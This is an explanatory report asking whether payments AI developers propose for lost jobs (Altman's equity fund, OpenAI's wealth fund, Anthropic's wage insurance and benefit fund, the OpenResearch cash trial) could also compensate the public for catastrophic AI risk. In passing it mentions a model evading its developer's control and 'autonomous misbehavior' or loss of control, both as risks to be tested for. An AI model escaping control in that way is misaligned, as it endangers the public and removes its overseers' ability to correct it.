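# Payments for Lost Jobs and Compensation for Catastrophic AI Risk

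## What it takes for a payment to settle a debt

For about ten years, AI companies and some of the people who run them have proposed or paid for basic income, cash studies, public wealth funds, and public shares of computing power, mostly in response to AI taking people's jobs. Some of the same companies also warn that AI could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control, but they tend to treat the two subjects separately. Fortune (2026) reported that policy proposals from the developer Anthropic include basic income and sovereign wealth funds among the responses to an "unprecedented" level of unemployment, and make separate suggestions for safety and security risks. The question is whether money that people receive for lost jobs can also compensate them for the danger.

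Suppose a woman processed insurance claims until her employer bought an AI system that does the same job and laid her off. She now receives $1,000 a month from a fund paid for by an AI company that publicly says its technology might cause a catastrophe. The money could be for several things, and the bank transfer would look the same for each. It might replace some or all of her lost wages, or it might be a gift or a share in the profits of an industry that learned from what she and everyone else wrote. The company might also regard it, now or later, as compensation for the danger.

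She is invented, but her case is close to real ones. In March 2026 two nonprofits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, were starting to send $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 workers who had lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI. According to a press report reposted by the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2026), the organisers had $300,000, enough to pay 25 people for the year, and hoped to distribute $3 million that year by pressing the major AI companies to contribute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed an earlier cash study that paid the same monthly sum, which OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024) describes. BIEN objected to calling the new programme a "basic income" because it uses that term for payments to everybody, and the organisers had selected these recipients because of a loss.

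From here on, displacement means the loss of work or wages because AI does what a person used to do for pay. The main difficulty is showing that AI caused the loss. Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers* recalls, for example, that when the games company Epic laid off more than 1,000 people, it stressed that it was not replacing them with AI.

Catastrophic risk here means a chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, sets a much lower bar. It uses the phrase for a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most advanced models will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The law firm Goodwin (2025) says the law's scenarios include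 a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. An AI-assisted attack on a chemical plant that killed sixty people would meet the statute's test but fall well short of the meaning here. The difference matters for compensation because there would still be courts, insurers and relatives after such an attack, while extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid.

Risk imposition is exposing someone to a chance of harm without their consent. The displacement claim is whatever people can demand, if anything, because they lost their work to AI. The risk claim is whatever they can demand, if anything, because AI development exposes them to catastrophic risk.

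### Compensation, redistribution, charity and benefit-sharing

Compensation is a payment that someone owes a person for a particular loss, wrong or exposure, the size of which sets the size of the payment. A driver who dents a parked car and pays the garage bill compensates the owner. In *Compensation and Redistribution*, the political theorist Robert Goodin says the usual aim is to restore an earlier state of affairs by giving the "full and perfect equivalent" of the thing lost. The philosopher Robert Nozick's standard, which Hayenhjelm quotes and then criticises in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, is that compensation is full when the person is no worse off with the act and the payment than she would have been with neither. Suppose the claims processor earned $4,000 a month and now earns $2,700 in a shop. A payment of $1,000 makes up most of the $1,300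 gap.

Compensation does not require anyone to be at fault. Goodin gives the examples of workers' compensation and New Zealand's accident scheme, which pay injured people regardless of fault. In his view, such schemes remedy "mere bads" rather than wrongs.

Redistribution moves income or wealth between people to reach a fairer or more secure distribution, whether or not anyone has been wronged. For example, a tax on high incomes can top up low wages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Redistribution* (2004) identifies a redistribution by whose holdings changed, from what starting point, through what mechanism and in which goods, and doesn't include a wrong among these criteria.

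A real programme can have some features of a payment that settles a debt and lack others. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reported that in October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden proposed a law that would let people draw unemployment benefits for 52 weeks, twice as long as before, if unemployment rose sharply. Goodin counts unemployment benefits as compensation because they usually rise with the wage a person has lost. But they are paid without blaming anyone, and the money does not come from whoever built the software.

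Charity is a gift that the giver could withhold without wronging the intended recipient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* contrasts it with justice: "We demand justice, but we beg for charity." In May 2026, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI committed an initial $250 million to grants, partnerships and direct work for workers and economies that AI disrupts, according to Allwork.Space's *OpenAI’s Nonprofit Arm Pledges $250 Million To Help Workers* (2026). A displaced worker who gets no grant has no complaint if the money is charity, but may well have one if the nonprofit is paying a debt that OpenAI owes.

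Benefit-sharing gives people part of the gains from AI, for any reason. The AI Pledge for Humanity, a public petition for an unconditional income, argues that everybody should have a share because AI learned from what everybody wrote, drew and composed, and relied on publicly funded research. People would not need to have lost a job or be in any danger to qualify.

A payment's name is a poor guide to which of these it is. "AI dividend" is the petition's term for the income it proposes, and it is also what the nonprofits call their programme of payments to the displaced workers. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes a plan of the same name by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who was then running for Congress. Bores would pay Americans directly because they "have a stake in those gains", and would spend some of the same money on job training and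 on government capacity to oversee AI safety. The phrase therefore covers a payment for a loss and two versions of a share in profits, and Bores's plan would also fund work on the risk, which is different from paying people for bearing it.

### Repairing a harm and sharing out a good

The contrast between compensation and redistribution roughly follows a division Aristotle drew in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Distributive justice concerns how honour, money and other divisible things are shared among the members of a political community. Corrective justice puts right wrongs in dealings between one person and another, whether those dealings are voluntary, such as loans and sales, or involuntary, such as theft and assault.

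Distribution follows a ratio. If two partners put 200 and 100 into a business and it makes 90, they take 60 and 30. Correction uses subtraction instead. If two people start with 10 each and one takes 3 from the other, they hold 13 and 7, so the judge takes 3 from the larger holding and adds it to the smaller. Aristotle says in a later chapter of Book 5 that it makes no difference whether a good man has defrauded a bad one or the reverse, because the judge treats the parties as equals and looks only at the injury. He admits that "gain" is an odd word for what an attacker gets by wounding someone. The attacker has nothing to hand back, so he has to make the harm good out of what he has.

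The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between corrective and distributive justice with a stolen computer. If Bill steals Alice's computer, he has to return it even if Alice has more than a fair distribution would give her. The duty is Bill's even if a third person, Charles, is richer still and less deserving. If Alice instead loses the computer in a boating accident, an insurance scheme may owe her a new one as a matter of distributive justice, but nobody owes her one as a matter of corrective justice. Philosophers disagree about how much fault corrective justice requires. Some would make people pay only for harm they caused deliberately or carelessly, others for any harm they caused. Whether a company that lawfully sells a useful product must pay for the harm it causes may depend on which view is right.

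Goodin argues that questions about fair shares run on a "separate track" from the duty to repair damage. A thief cannot excuse himself by saying that an ideal tax system would have taken the same amount from his victim. Goodin's main thesis is that the two kinds of justice are compatible. For example, an insurer can pay a rich householder in full for a fire, and the state can tax some of that money away the next year. A person may therefore have claims of both kinds at once, but this does not settle which kind, if any, the claims processor has.

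### Six questions that identify a debt

To tell whether a payment settles a debt, we first have to know which debt it is. Six questions identify it: on what ground it is owed, who owes it, to whom, how much, when it is due, and what counts as settling it. Commercial lawyers have answered most of these questions, and UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules of private law, includes many of the answers in its *Principles* for international contracts. No contract links an AI developer to the public, so these rules apply here only by analogy.

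The ground of a payment is the fact that makes it owed, such as a lost wage or an imposed risk. It usually determines who the parties are. A payment for a lost wage is owed to the worker who lost it, while a payment for an imposed risk is owed to everyone exposed to that risk, including retired people, who have no job to lose.

UNIDROIT's rule is full compensation for the harm, including gains the person missed and subtracting any cost or harm the event spared her. A court may compensate a lost chance in proportion to its probability. A creditor may generally refuse a partial or early payment, unless she has no legitimate interest in refusing. It is harder to say when payment is due if it is owed for a danger. Hayenhjelm separates exposing people to a risk from harming some of them later, and compensation for each could fall due at a different time. An advance payment compensates people for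 a risk before anyone knows whether the harm will happen.

The last question, what settles the debt, is easy to overlook because the answer is so often money. Hayenhjelm's counter-example is the Bullingdon Club, a student dining society with a reputation for wrecking restaurants after its annual dinner and paying generously for the damage. The owners recovered the cost of the broken furniture, and perhaps more, but they got no sign that the club thought it had done wrong or would stop. The money settled the debt for the furniture, but if the club also owed the owners something for its contempt, money handed over in that spirit did not settle the whole debt.

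### Two debts between neighbours

Suppose Ben borrowed $600 from his neighbour Alma in March and promised to repay it on 1 June. In May he reversed his car into her fence, and the repair cost her $300.

| Question | The loan | The fence |
|---|---|---|
| On what ground? | Ben borrowed money | Ben damaged her property |
| Owed by whom? | Ben | Ben |
| To whom? | Alma | Alma |
| In what amount? | $600 | $300 |
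| Payable when? | 1 June | When Alma shows him the bill |
| Settled by what? | Money | Money |

Alma shows Ben the bill in May, and on 1 June he gives her $600. The parties are the same, and both debts are in dollars and due. This is about as favourable a case as one could build for letting a single payment settle both debts, but Alma is still $300 short.

Under UNIDROIT's rules for deciding which debt the $600 goes to, Ben may name the debt when he pays. If he doesn't, Alma may name it within a reasonable time, provided the debt she picks is due and undisputed. If she doesn't either, a list of tie-breakers applies, starting with whichever debt is due or falls due first. If none of them settles the matter, the payment is split in proportion to the debts. That would put $400 towards the loan and $200 towards the fence, leaving $200 owed on the loan and $100 on the fence. However the $600 is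 divided, Ben still owes $300. Trans-Lex, an online collection of principles of commercial law, explains in its commentary that the rule is for payments too small to cover every debt. It determines which debt is left over. To clear both, Ben has to pay $900, which he can do in a single payment.

Some cases only look like exceptions. If Alma takes the $600 and tells Ben to forget the rest, she has released him from $300 that he never paid. If Ben and his insurer both owe her for the fence, $300 from either settles both claims, because they rest on a single loss. Another is offset, which means subtracting a benefit someone has received from what that person is owed. If the new panels save Alma $50 that she was about to spend on painting the old ones, UNIDROIT's rule would deduct the $50, because the crash itself spared her the expense. The tomatoes Ben brought round in April don't reduce what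 he owes unless the two of them agreed that they would.

A debtor has to name the debt at the time of payment. Under this rule, an AI company that had paid for years in the name of lost jobs could not later count that money as compensation for the risk. If the company had not said what the payments were for, the claims processor could not assign her $1,000 to the risk claim either, because that claim is disputed.

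All this assumes that there are two debts, and we cannot infer from the neighbours' case that AI developers owe anyone anything. Someone who accepts both claims has to ask whether $1,000 a month is enough for the two together, or whether they overlap like the claims on Ben and his insurer. Someone else may accept only the displacement claim, on the view that a harm that has not happened is not a loss. Others may accept only the risk claim. They could argue that inventors have never owed anything to the people whose jobs their machines replaced, but that endangering everybody's life does create a debt. A person who thinks that neither claim is a debt can still favour the monthly payment as redistribution or as a gift.

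## What AI developers have offered and the reasons they give

In essays, policy papers and interviews, AI developers have nearly always said their payments would make up for lost work or give people a fair share of new wealth. None of the proposals below offers people money for living with a risk of catastrophe, although Sam Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all warned of one. They propose to address that risk with tests, audits, defences and delays.

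### A yearly payment from companies and land

Altman (2021) made the oldest and most detailed of these proposals in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He predicted that software would do more and more of the work people do now, that power would shift from labour to capital, and that without a change of policy "most people will end up worse off than they are today." He therefore proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain valuation would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and owners of private land would pay it 2.5% of the land's value in dollars. The fund would make a yearly payment to every citizen over 18.

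Altman valued US companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion, and assumed that both would roughly double in ten years. He subtracted 15% because the tax would lower prices, which leaves $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, which Altman gives as about $13,500. He expected the money to buy more than it does today because AI would make most things cheaper. If the fund passed on what it received, about $8,500 of each payment would be in shares and $5,100 in cash.

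The claims processor from the previous section, whose pay fell by $1,300 a month, would get $1,125 a month from the fund. A neighbour who kept her job and a retired surgeon would each get the same. The payment does not depend on what anyone has lost, so in this report's terms it is redistribution with some benefit-sharing. Altman's reasons fit that description. He says that including everyone in the economy is fair, makes society more stable and produces more growth, and that people who own part of the country's companies will want them to do well.

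Altman's argument for taxing land comes closer to treating the payments as a debt. Land becomes more valuable because of the businesses, transport and restaurants around it. The owner did not do all that work, so Altman thinks it fair to share the gain with the people who did. The AI Pledge for Humanity makes a similar argument about AI systems that learned from millions of people's writing, but Altman does not.

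Two of the conditions also make the fund look more like a state pension than the repayment of a debt. The full 2.5% rate would apply only once the economy had grown by 50% after the law passed, so the size of the payment would depend on how much there was to share. Nobody could sell future payments or borrow against them.

Altman describes the arrangement as an exchange, writing that the new social contract will be "a floor for everyone in exchange for a ..." In other words, the public gets a minimum income and accepts that there is no limit on how rich anyone may become. He does not ask the public to accept a danger in return for the money, and the essay does not discuss catastrophic risk.

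### Computing power instead of money

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Altman wondered whether people might one day receive computing power rather than dollars. Under what he called universal basic compute, everyone would get a share of the capacity that runs an advanced AI model, which they could use, sell, or donate to something like cancer research. He liked the idea because people would own part of what makes the economy productive.

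He did not say how big the slice would be, who would supply it, or how someone with no use for it would find a buyer. The claims processor needs money for rent, so she would have to sell her slice at the market price while millions of other people were selling theirs. If it brings in $500 a month in the first year and the price of computing then halves, she gets $250 a month in the second year unless her slice doubles in size. The gap in her wages is still $1,300. Somebody starting an AI business might do very well out of the same slice. A share of computing power could be a sensible way to spread the gains from AI, but it would not reliably replace a wage.

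In 2025, Altman used the phrase "universal extreme wealth" for a similar hope, that everyone would own a share of what AI produces. He again did not say how much people would receive or who would pay. In 2026 he said that he believed less in universal basic income than he once had. By then he had backed a large study of monthly cash payments, which the next section covers. His views had changed less than this suggests, because in 2021 he already wanted citizens to hold shares and thought that taxing income had not worked well to reduce inequality.

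### OpenAI's public wealth fund and the 5% stake

OpenAI published a 13-page policy proposal in April 2026. Its introduction to the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Fortune (2026) reported that some critics called the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism". One of the ideas is a Public Wealth Fund, which would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who have no investments, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would buy long-term assets in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens.

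OpenAI did not say how much money the fund would need or where it would come from. In a passage quoted by Futurism, the company leaves governments and AI developers to work out "how to best seed the fund". In its summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, OpenAI proposes the fund "so all citizens share directly in AI-driven economic growth." The Decoder reports that the worry behind the proposal is that the gains could end up with "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

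A separate item in the same summary covers people who lose their jobs. OpenAI would first make sure that existing programmes such as unemployment insurance and food assistance work properly, then add cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI passes a set threshold. The claims processor could therefore receive two payments, one because she is a citizen and one because AI has disrupted the labour market. Another item, "efficiency dividends", would have employers turn the savings from AI into better pay, better benefits or shorter hours. This would help her former colleagues but not her, because she no longer has an employer. The item closest to universal basic compute is a "Right to AI", meaning affordable access and training for everyone.

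In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early, and Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quoted a person familiar with them who called them "very preliminary". Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays the state's residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth. Another possibility, according to Axios, was to put shares into "Trump accounts", the government's new investment accounts for children.

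OpenAI was valued at $852 billion at the time, so a 5% stake was worth about $42.6 billion. Divided among Altman's figure of 250 million adults, that would be a one-time payment of about $170 each. If the fund instead kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value every year, each adult would get about $7 a year, or about $70 if ten companies as large as OpenAI each contributed 5%. The shares could become much more valuable, but at anything close to these prices the payments could not replace a lost wage. OpenAI's stated aim was to give the public a share of the "upside", not to replace wages.

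The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, says in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* that it wants to help turn ideas such as wealth funds and taxes on windfall profits into testable designs. It hopes to give people "durable stakes in the systems creating value."

### Anthropic's plans for people who lose work

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes a response to job losses that would grow with the problem. Governments would begin by collecting better data on displacement. They would also pay for training, offer wage insurance, and give employers tax incentives to keep their staff. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce would need long-term income support, perhaps through universal basic income. Taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes could pay for it. He also mentions the option of a capital account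 for everybody.

Wage insurance is the only one of these payments whose size depends on what a particular person has lost. Amodei explains that it would "compensate people when they have to take a lower-paying job" by paying them the difference between their old and new salaries. The claims processor, who now works in a shop, would get the whole $1,300 a month, which is what a compensation scheme would pay her. But the purpose is to keep people working, and has little to do with repairing a wrong. In a footnote, Amodei says that the insurance gives people an extra incentive to move to a new job and start training for a new career, even when the move is painful. If she stayed at home and looked for a job at her old salary, wage insurance would pay her nothing.

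For the long-term support, Amodei gives a reason much like Altman's. He sees a risk that AI will bring both very fast growth and very high inequality, and says the hard part would then be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits". He thinks people also need "meaning, purpose, and agency", which he considers more important than money in the end and says policy cannot directly supply. On that view, a monthly payment could replace the claims processor's lost wages without making up for everything she lost with her job.

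Alongside the essay, Anthropic announced $200 million for research rather than for workers. The company said the money would go to research trials and evaluations of promising policies, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*.

Anthropic made a larger commitment in October. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. The board could add another 2% for every 50% that the company's value rose above a set baseline. If the baseline were $100 billion, the fund would start with $5 billion. After the first 50% rise, it could hold 7% of a $150 billion company, or $10.5 billion, more than double its starting value.

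The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations", and Anthropic gives instability for workers as an example of a problem the fund could work on. Anthropic says it does most of the work towards its mission, including safety research, inside the company. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) adds that, together with earlier pledges by founders and employees, the plan would dedicate roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to the public good.

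The fund would be a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, and nobody outside the company could yet claim anything from it. On 21 October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that stockholders still had to approve the fund and that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee it or who would receive support. Unless the company sets rules that entitle people to payments, a displaced worker who gets nothing will have no more claim to payment than someone a charity has passed over.

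### Musk's universal high income

Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, has made the largest promise, with the least explanation. In November 2023, speaking with the British prime minister Rishi Sunak after the UK's AI safety summit, he predicted that AI would eventually be able to do every job. People would work only if they wanted to, and would have a "universal high income" rather than a basic one. He did not say who would pay this income or how high it would be.

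Musk made a more concrete promise in October 2026. He said he would give one share of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, "to every kid in America" the following year, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The shares would go to all children, including those of billionaires, and a displaced worker without children would get nothing.

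### What the same people prescribe for the danger

The developers have publicly acknowledged the risk. In a 2015 blog post, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he and Amodei, along with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two months earlier, Musk had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In his 2026 essay, Amodei writes of "autonomous misbehavior that in extreme cases could even threaten humanity itself".

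Amodei deals with that danger in one section of the essay and with lost work in the next. He compares advanced AI models to aircraft, which must pass tests before carrying passengers. He proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If models did not meet high standards, "their release should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly. Amodei uses the word "compensate" when discussing lower-paid jobs but not when discussing these risks. Anthropic also separated the two subjects in its proposals. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that the company released two policy frameworks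 with the essay, one on regulating the most advanced AI and one on job losses.

Amodei warned in June that stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble the materials for nuclear weapons. In November 2026, he called for some stricter measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Governments would be able to block risky training as well as risky releases, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He still opposed a general pause. Of these measures, the waiting period comes closest to making developers pay for the risk, since a delay of two or three months could be very expensive. The public would receive none of that money, but there would be more time for someone to find a dangerous fault.

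OpenAI divides its list of 20 ideas the same way. The wealth fund is one of eleven under "Building an Open Economy". The other nine, under "Building a Resilient Society", include audits of the most capable models before and after release, a system for reporting accidents and near-misses, and an international network to respond to crises. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes the paper's call for playbooks to "contain dangerous AI systems once they have been released". None of the nine is a payment to the people such a system would endanger.

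Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much power an evaluator should have. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, compared Anthropic's framework with a governance proposal that OpenAI had published eight days earlier, and found that OpenAI's evaluator could not stop a company from deploying a model. Anthropic's plan would let the government do so. In a separate appeal to Congress, OpenAI asked for safety requirements on "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems. The disagreement is about how to prevent a catastrophe, and neither company's position in it includes paying people for the risk that prevention fails.

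On the day OpenAI released its 20 ideas, Altman and two colleagues discussed them at a public event, *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026). Altman expected that somebody would eventually use an AI model to develop a pathogen, so the world would need detection systems and rapid treatments. He said this "doesn't get us off the hook" and that companies like his would still have to build safe models. His colleague Adrien Ecoffet proposed borrowing from aviation, where companies report even minor incidents to a shared database so that others can learn from them.

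It would be unfair to read all this as a refusal to compensate anyone. A person drafting a law on testing has no particular reason to discuss compensation, and many people would rather have a safer model than a cheque, though someone could want both. The developers' words do matter for payments they have already described. If OpenAI or Anthropic later said that its fund had been paying people for the danger all along, nothing in these proposals would support the claim.

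### Where the payments and the danger come closest

OpenAI introduces its 20 ideas by saying that both the changes it expects and the "potential risks we foresee" require much more than current policy. It gives the wealth fund a separate purpose and doesn't propose that the public accept some danger in return for audits and a share of the wealth, though one could read the introduction as outlining such a bargain.

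At the April event, OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, talked about AI creating "new externalities". An externality is a cost that an activity puts on others and that its price does not include, such as the smoke from a factory. Economists often recommend charging the factory for the smoke. Achiam was thinking of cyberattacks, disease and threats to the food supply. He instead recommended using AI to build defences so good that attacks would cost too much to be worth trying, which would put costs only on the attackers.

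Among the AI developers' proposals, the closest to paying people for a burden that AI puts on them is in Amodei's essay. Data centres can push up local power prices, and Amodei says that AI companies should pay to absorb the increases and that Anthropic has already pledged to do so. If a new data centre would add $8 a month to a household's bill, the company would cover the $8. Amodei therefore accepts, at least for electricity, that a developer should pay for what it imposes on bystanders. He does not say whether the same holds for a small chance of being killed. A utility can work out the $8, while experts disagree enormously about the chance of a catastrophe. Payment for that risk would therefore be much harder to calculate, but the difficulty does not explain why nothing would be owed.

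The proposed government stake in OpenAI would create a conflict of interest over safety. As Axios pointed out, a government that owned part of the company would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit the release of a model.

The table applies the six questions from the previous section to each proposal. None of the developers says that a payment would settle a debt, so the last column gives only the form the payment would take.

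| Proposal | On what ground? | Paid by whom? | To whom? | How much? | When? | In what form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund (Altman, 2021) | Sharing the wealth AI creates | Large companies and landowners | US citizens over 18 | About $13,500 a year after ten years | Yearly; full rate after 50% growth | Dollars and shares |
| Universal basic compute (Altman, 2024) | Owning part of what AI produces | Not stated | Everyone | Not stated | Not stated | Computing power |
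| Universal extreme wealth (Altman, 2025) | Owning part of what AI produces | Not stated | Everyone | Not stated | Not stated | An ownership share |
| Public Wealth Fund (OpenAI, April 2026) | Sharing AI-driven growth | For governments and AI companies to decide | Every citizen | Not stated | Not stated | Investment returns |
| Wage insurance (Amodei, June 2026) | Helping people move to new jobs | Not stated | Workers who take lower-paid jobs | Old salary minus new salary | After the move | Money |
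| Basic income (Amodei, June 2026) | A lasting fall in demand for labour | AI companies or investors, through taxes | A large part of the workforce, or everyone | Not stated | If the fall is large and permanent | Money |
| 5% stake (OpenAI, July 2026) | Sharing the "upside" | OpenAI and, it hopes, other developers | The public, through the government | About $42.6 billion from OpenAI | Talks only | Shares, perhaps dividends |
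| Public Benefit Fund (Anthropic, October 2026) | Anthropic's mission, with job disruption as an example | Anthropic | Not disclosed | 5% of shares, plus possible steps of 2% | After stockholder approval | Donations or direct payments |
| Universal high income (Musk, 2023) | AI can do every job | Not stated | Everyone | "High" | When AI does the work | Income |

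## What the OpenAI-backed cash study tested and found

In November 2020, OpenResearch, a nonprofit lab with Altman on its board, started a three-year cash trial in Texas and Illinois. Altman and OpenAI were among its backers, and people were already receiving money when he published his 2021 plan for a yearly payment to every adult. Eva Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, was one of the lead researchers. Her department traces the project to Altman's view that people may need a basic income once AI does their work, but participants did not need to have lost a job.

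### Who paid

The same account from Toronto says that OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million that participants received. That total matches the payments, since a thousand people received $36,000 each over three years and two thousand received $1,800 each, which comes to $39.6 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food* lists personal gifts of $14 million from Altman, $15 million from the Twitter founder Jack Dorsey and $6.5 million from Sid Sijbrandij, a co-founder of the software company GitLab. It puts the amount distributed at $45 million, about $5 million more than the payments add up to. According to The Hustle's *What happened in Sam Altman's basic income study*, Altman raised $46 million on top of his own $14 million, for a total of $60 million. If OpenAI's $24 million was separate from his personal gift, the four contributions add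 up to $59.5 million, which is close to that total. Federal research grants paid for some of the design and analysis.

OpenAI's nonprofit listed the study among its "charitable initiatives" in its 2024 tax return, and nobody involved described the money as payment of a debt. The local organisations that sent it out treated it as a gift, so the recipients owed no tax on it.

### How the lottery worked

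According to *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), two nonprofits recruited people aged 21 to 40 in ten Texas counties, including the Dallas area, and nine Illinois counties, including the Chicago area. Their 2019 household income could not exceed three times the federal poverty line. It averaged about $29,900, so $1,000 a month raised a typical household's income by about 40%. The nonprofits excluded people in subsidised housing and households where someone received certain federal benefits, mainly for disability, because the extra money might have made them lose that support.

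Most participants had answered a letter offering "$50 or more" a month. Once all 3,000 had enrolled, the researchers randomly chose 1,000 to get $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 got $50 a month. Nobody had to work, look for work or answer the researchers' questions to keep the money.

Because the study assigned the larger payment at random, the two groups were alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody had measured. Any later difference beyond what chance would produce came from the extra $950 a month. Incomes rose in both groups during the study, so comparing recipients with their own past would have been misleading. The $50 helped keep the control group in touch, and 96% of participants answered the last main survey, about two and a half years in.

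### Work and income

People who got the larger payment worked 1.4 fewer hours a week than the control group, and the share of them with a job was 3.9 percentage points lower. Excluding the transfer, their individual income was about $1,800 a year lower. These figures come from the September 2025 revision of the paper. In the first version, from 2024, employment was 2.0 points lower and income was $1,500 lower, and most press reports used those numbers.

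The employment figure is uncertain. The difference was 2.2 points in surveys and 6.6 in the records that employers file with state unemployment agencies. Surveys depend on what people choose to report, and the records miss contract and gig work, so Vivalt and colleagues combined the two. Given the margin of error, the true fall could plausibly be between about half a point and about seven points.

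Partners cut their hours by roughly as much as the recipients did. Vivalt and colleagues' best estimate is that household income, excluding the transfer, fell by $3,300 a year. Recipients got $11,400 a year more than people in the control group, so their households earned about 29 cents less for each extra dollar and still ended up about $8,100 a year ahead. Some of the lost earnings may be an investment in education or training, which Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026) found was more common among other members of the household in *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*. However, they also found that partners were less likely to be promoted or move to a better job.

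The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported that the money seemed to let people be choosier about the jobs they applied for. Vivalt and colleagues asked about many aspects of job quality but found no improvement, and they could rule out wage gains of more than 60 cents. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but no more likely to do it.

They spent much of the time they gained on leisure, which would count as a loss in a study that measured only earnings. According to the Toronto account, someone like Maggie, a single mother of eight who had been driving a school bus and supporting adults with disabilities, could now watch almost a whole film each week.

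### Spending, health and politics

Most of the money went on living costs. In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that household spending rose by at least $300 a month, with housing, food and cars the largest items. After adjusting for the purchases people tend to forget when asked, they estimated that households spent between 56 and 74 cents of each extra dollar. Together with the 29 cents of earnings that households gave up, this accounts for nearly all of each dollar.

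The payments had almost no effect on recipients' net worth, because they owned slightly more but also owed more. Their credit scores improved, but bankruptcies and missed payments did not change. According to The Decoder, spending on financial help for other people rose by 26%, the largest percentage increase of any spending category.

The effects on health were disappointing. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large improvements in stress and food security, but they did not last. After the first year there was no gain in mental health, and neither clinical tests nor people's own reports showed better physical health. Recipients did go to hospitals, emergency departments and dentists more often. They may have been getting care they had needed for years, in which case three years may be too short to see the benefit. The results for parents were somewhat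 better. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely.

In *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (2024), Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues found that the money had no effect on political participation and little effect on political preferences. They found some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, including as a condition for government help. Studies of government payments have found different political effects, and Broockman and colleagues think the contrast helps explain why. People may care where a payment comes from as well as how large it is.

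### Low-income adults and displaced workers

The study did not test basic income as an answer to job losses, although Gizmodo's *Sam Altman-Funded Study Finds UBI Won't Save Us From AI* treated the results as a verdict on it. The claims processor from the first section earned $48,000 a year in her old job, which would have been too much for her to join the study if she had lived alone. Of the participants, 58% had a job at the start, so the $1,000 came on top of their wages, while for her it would replace only part of a lost wage. She also couldn't choose to work an hour less, as someone with a job can, because her occupation has disappeared. We can't tell from the data whether the money would do more for her stress and health than it did for the participants, or less because she would still be poorer than before.

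The payments were also temporary, and the nonprofits kept reminding people when they would end. Few people would give up a career for three years of $1,000 a month. More might if the money continued for life, though a lifelong income could also give them a sense of security that temporary payments do not. And the study paid only 1,000 people across nineteen counties, too few to affect rents or wages. If every adult in Chicago got the same sum, landlords could charge more and shops might need more staff.

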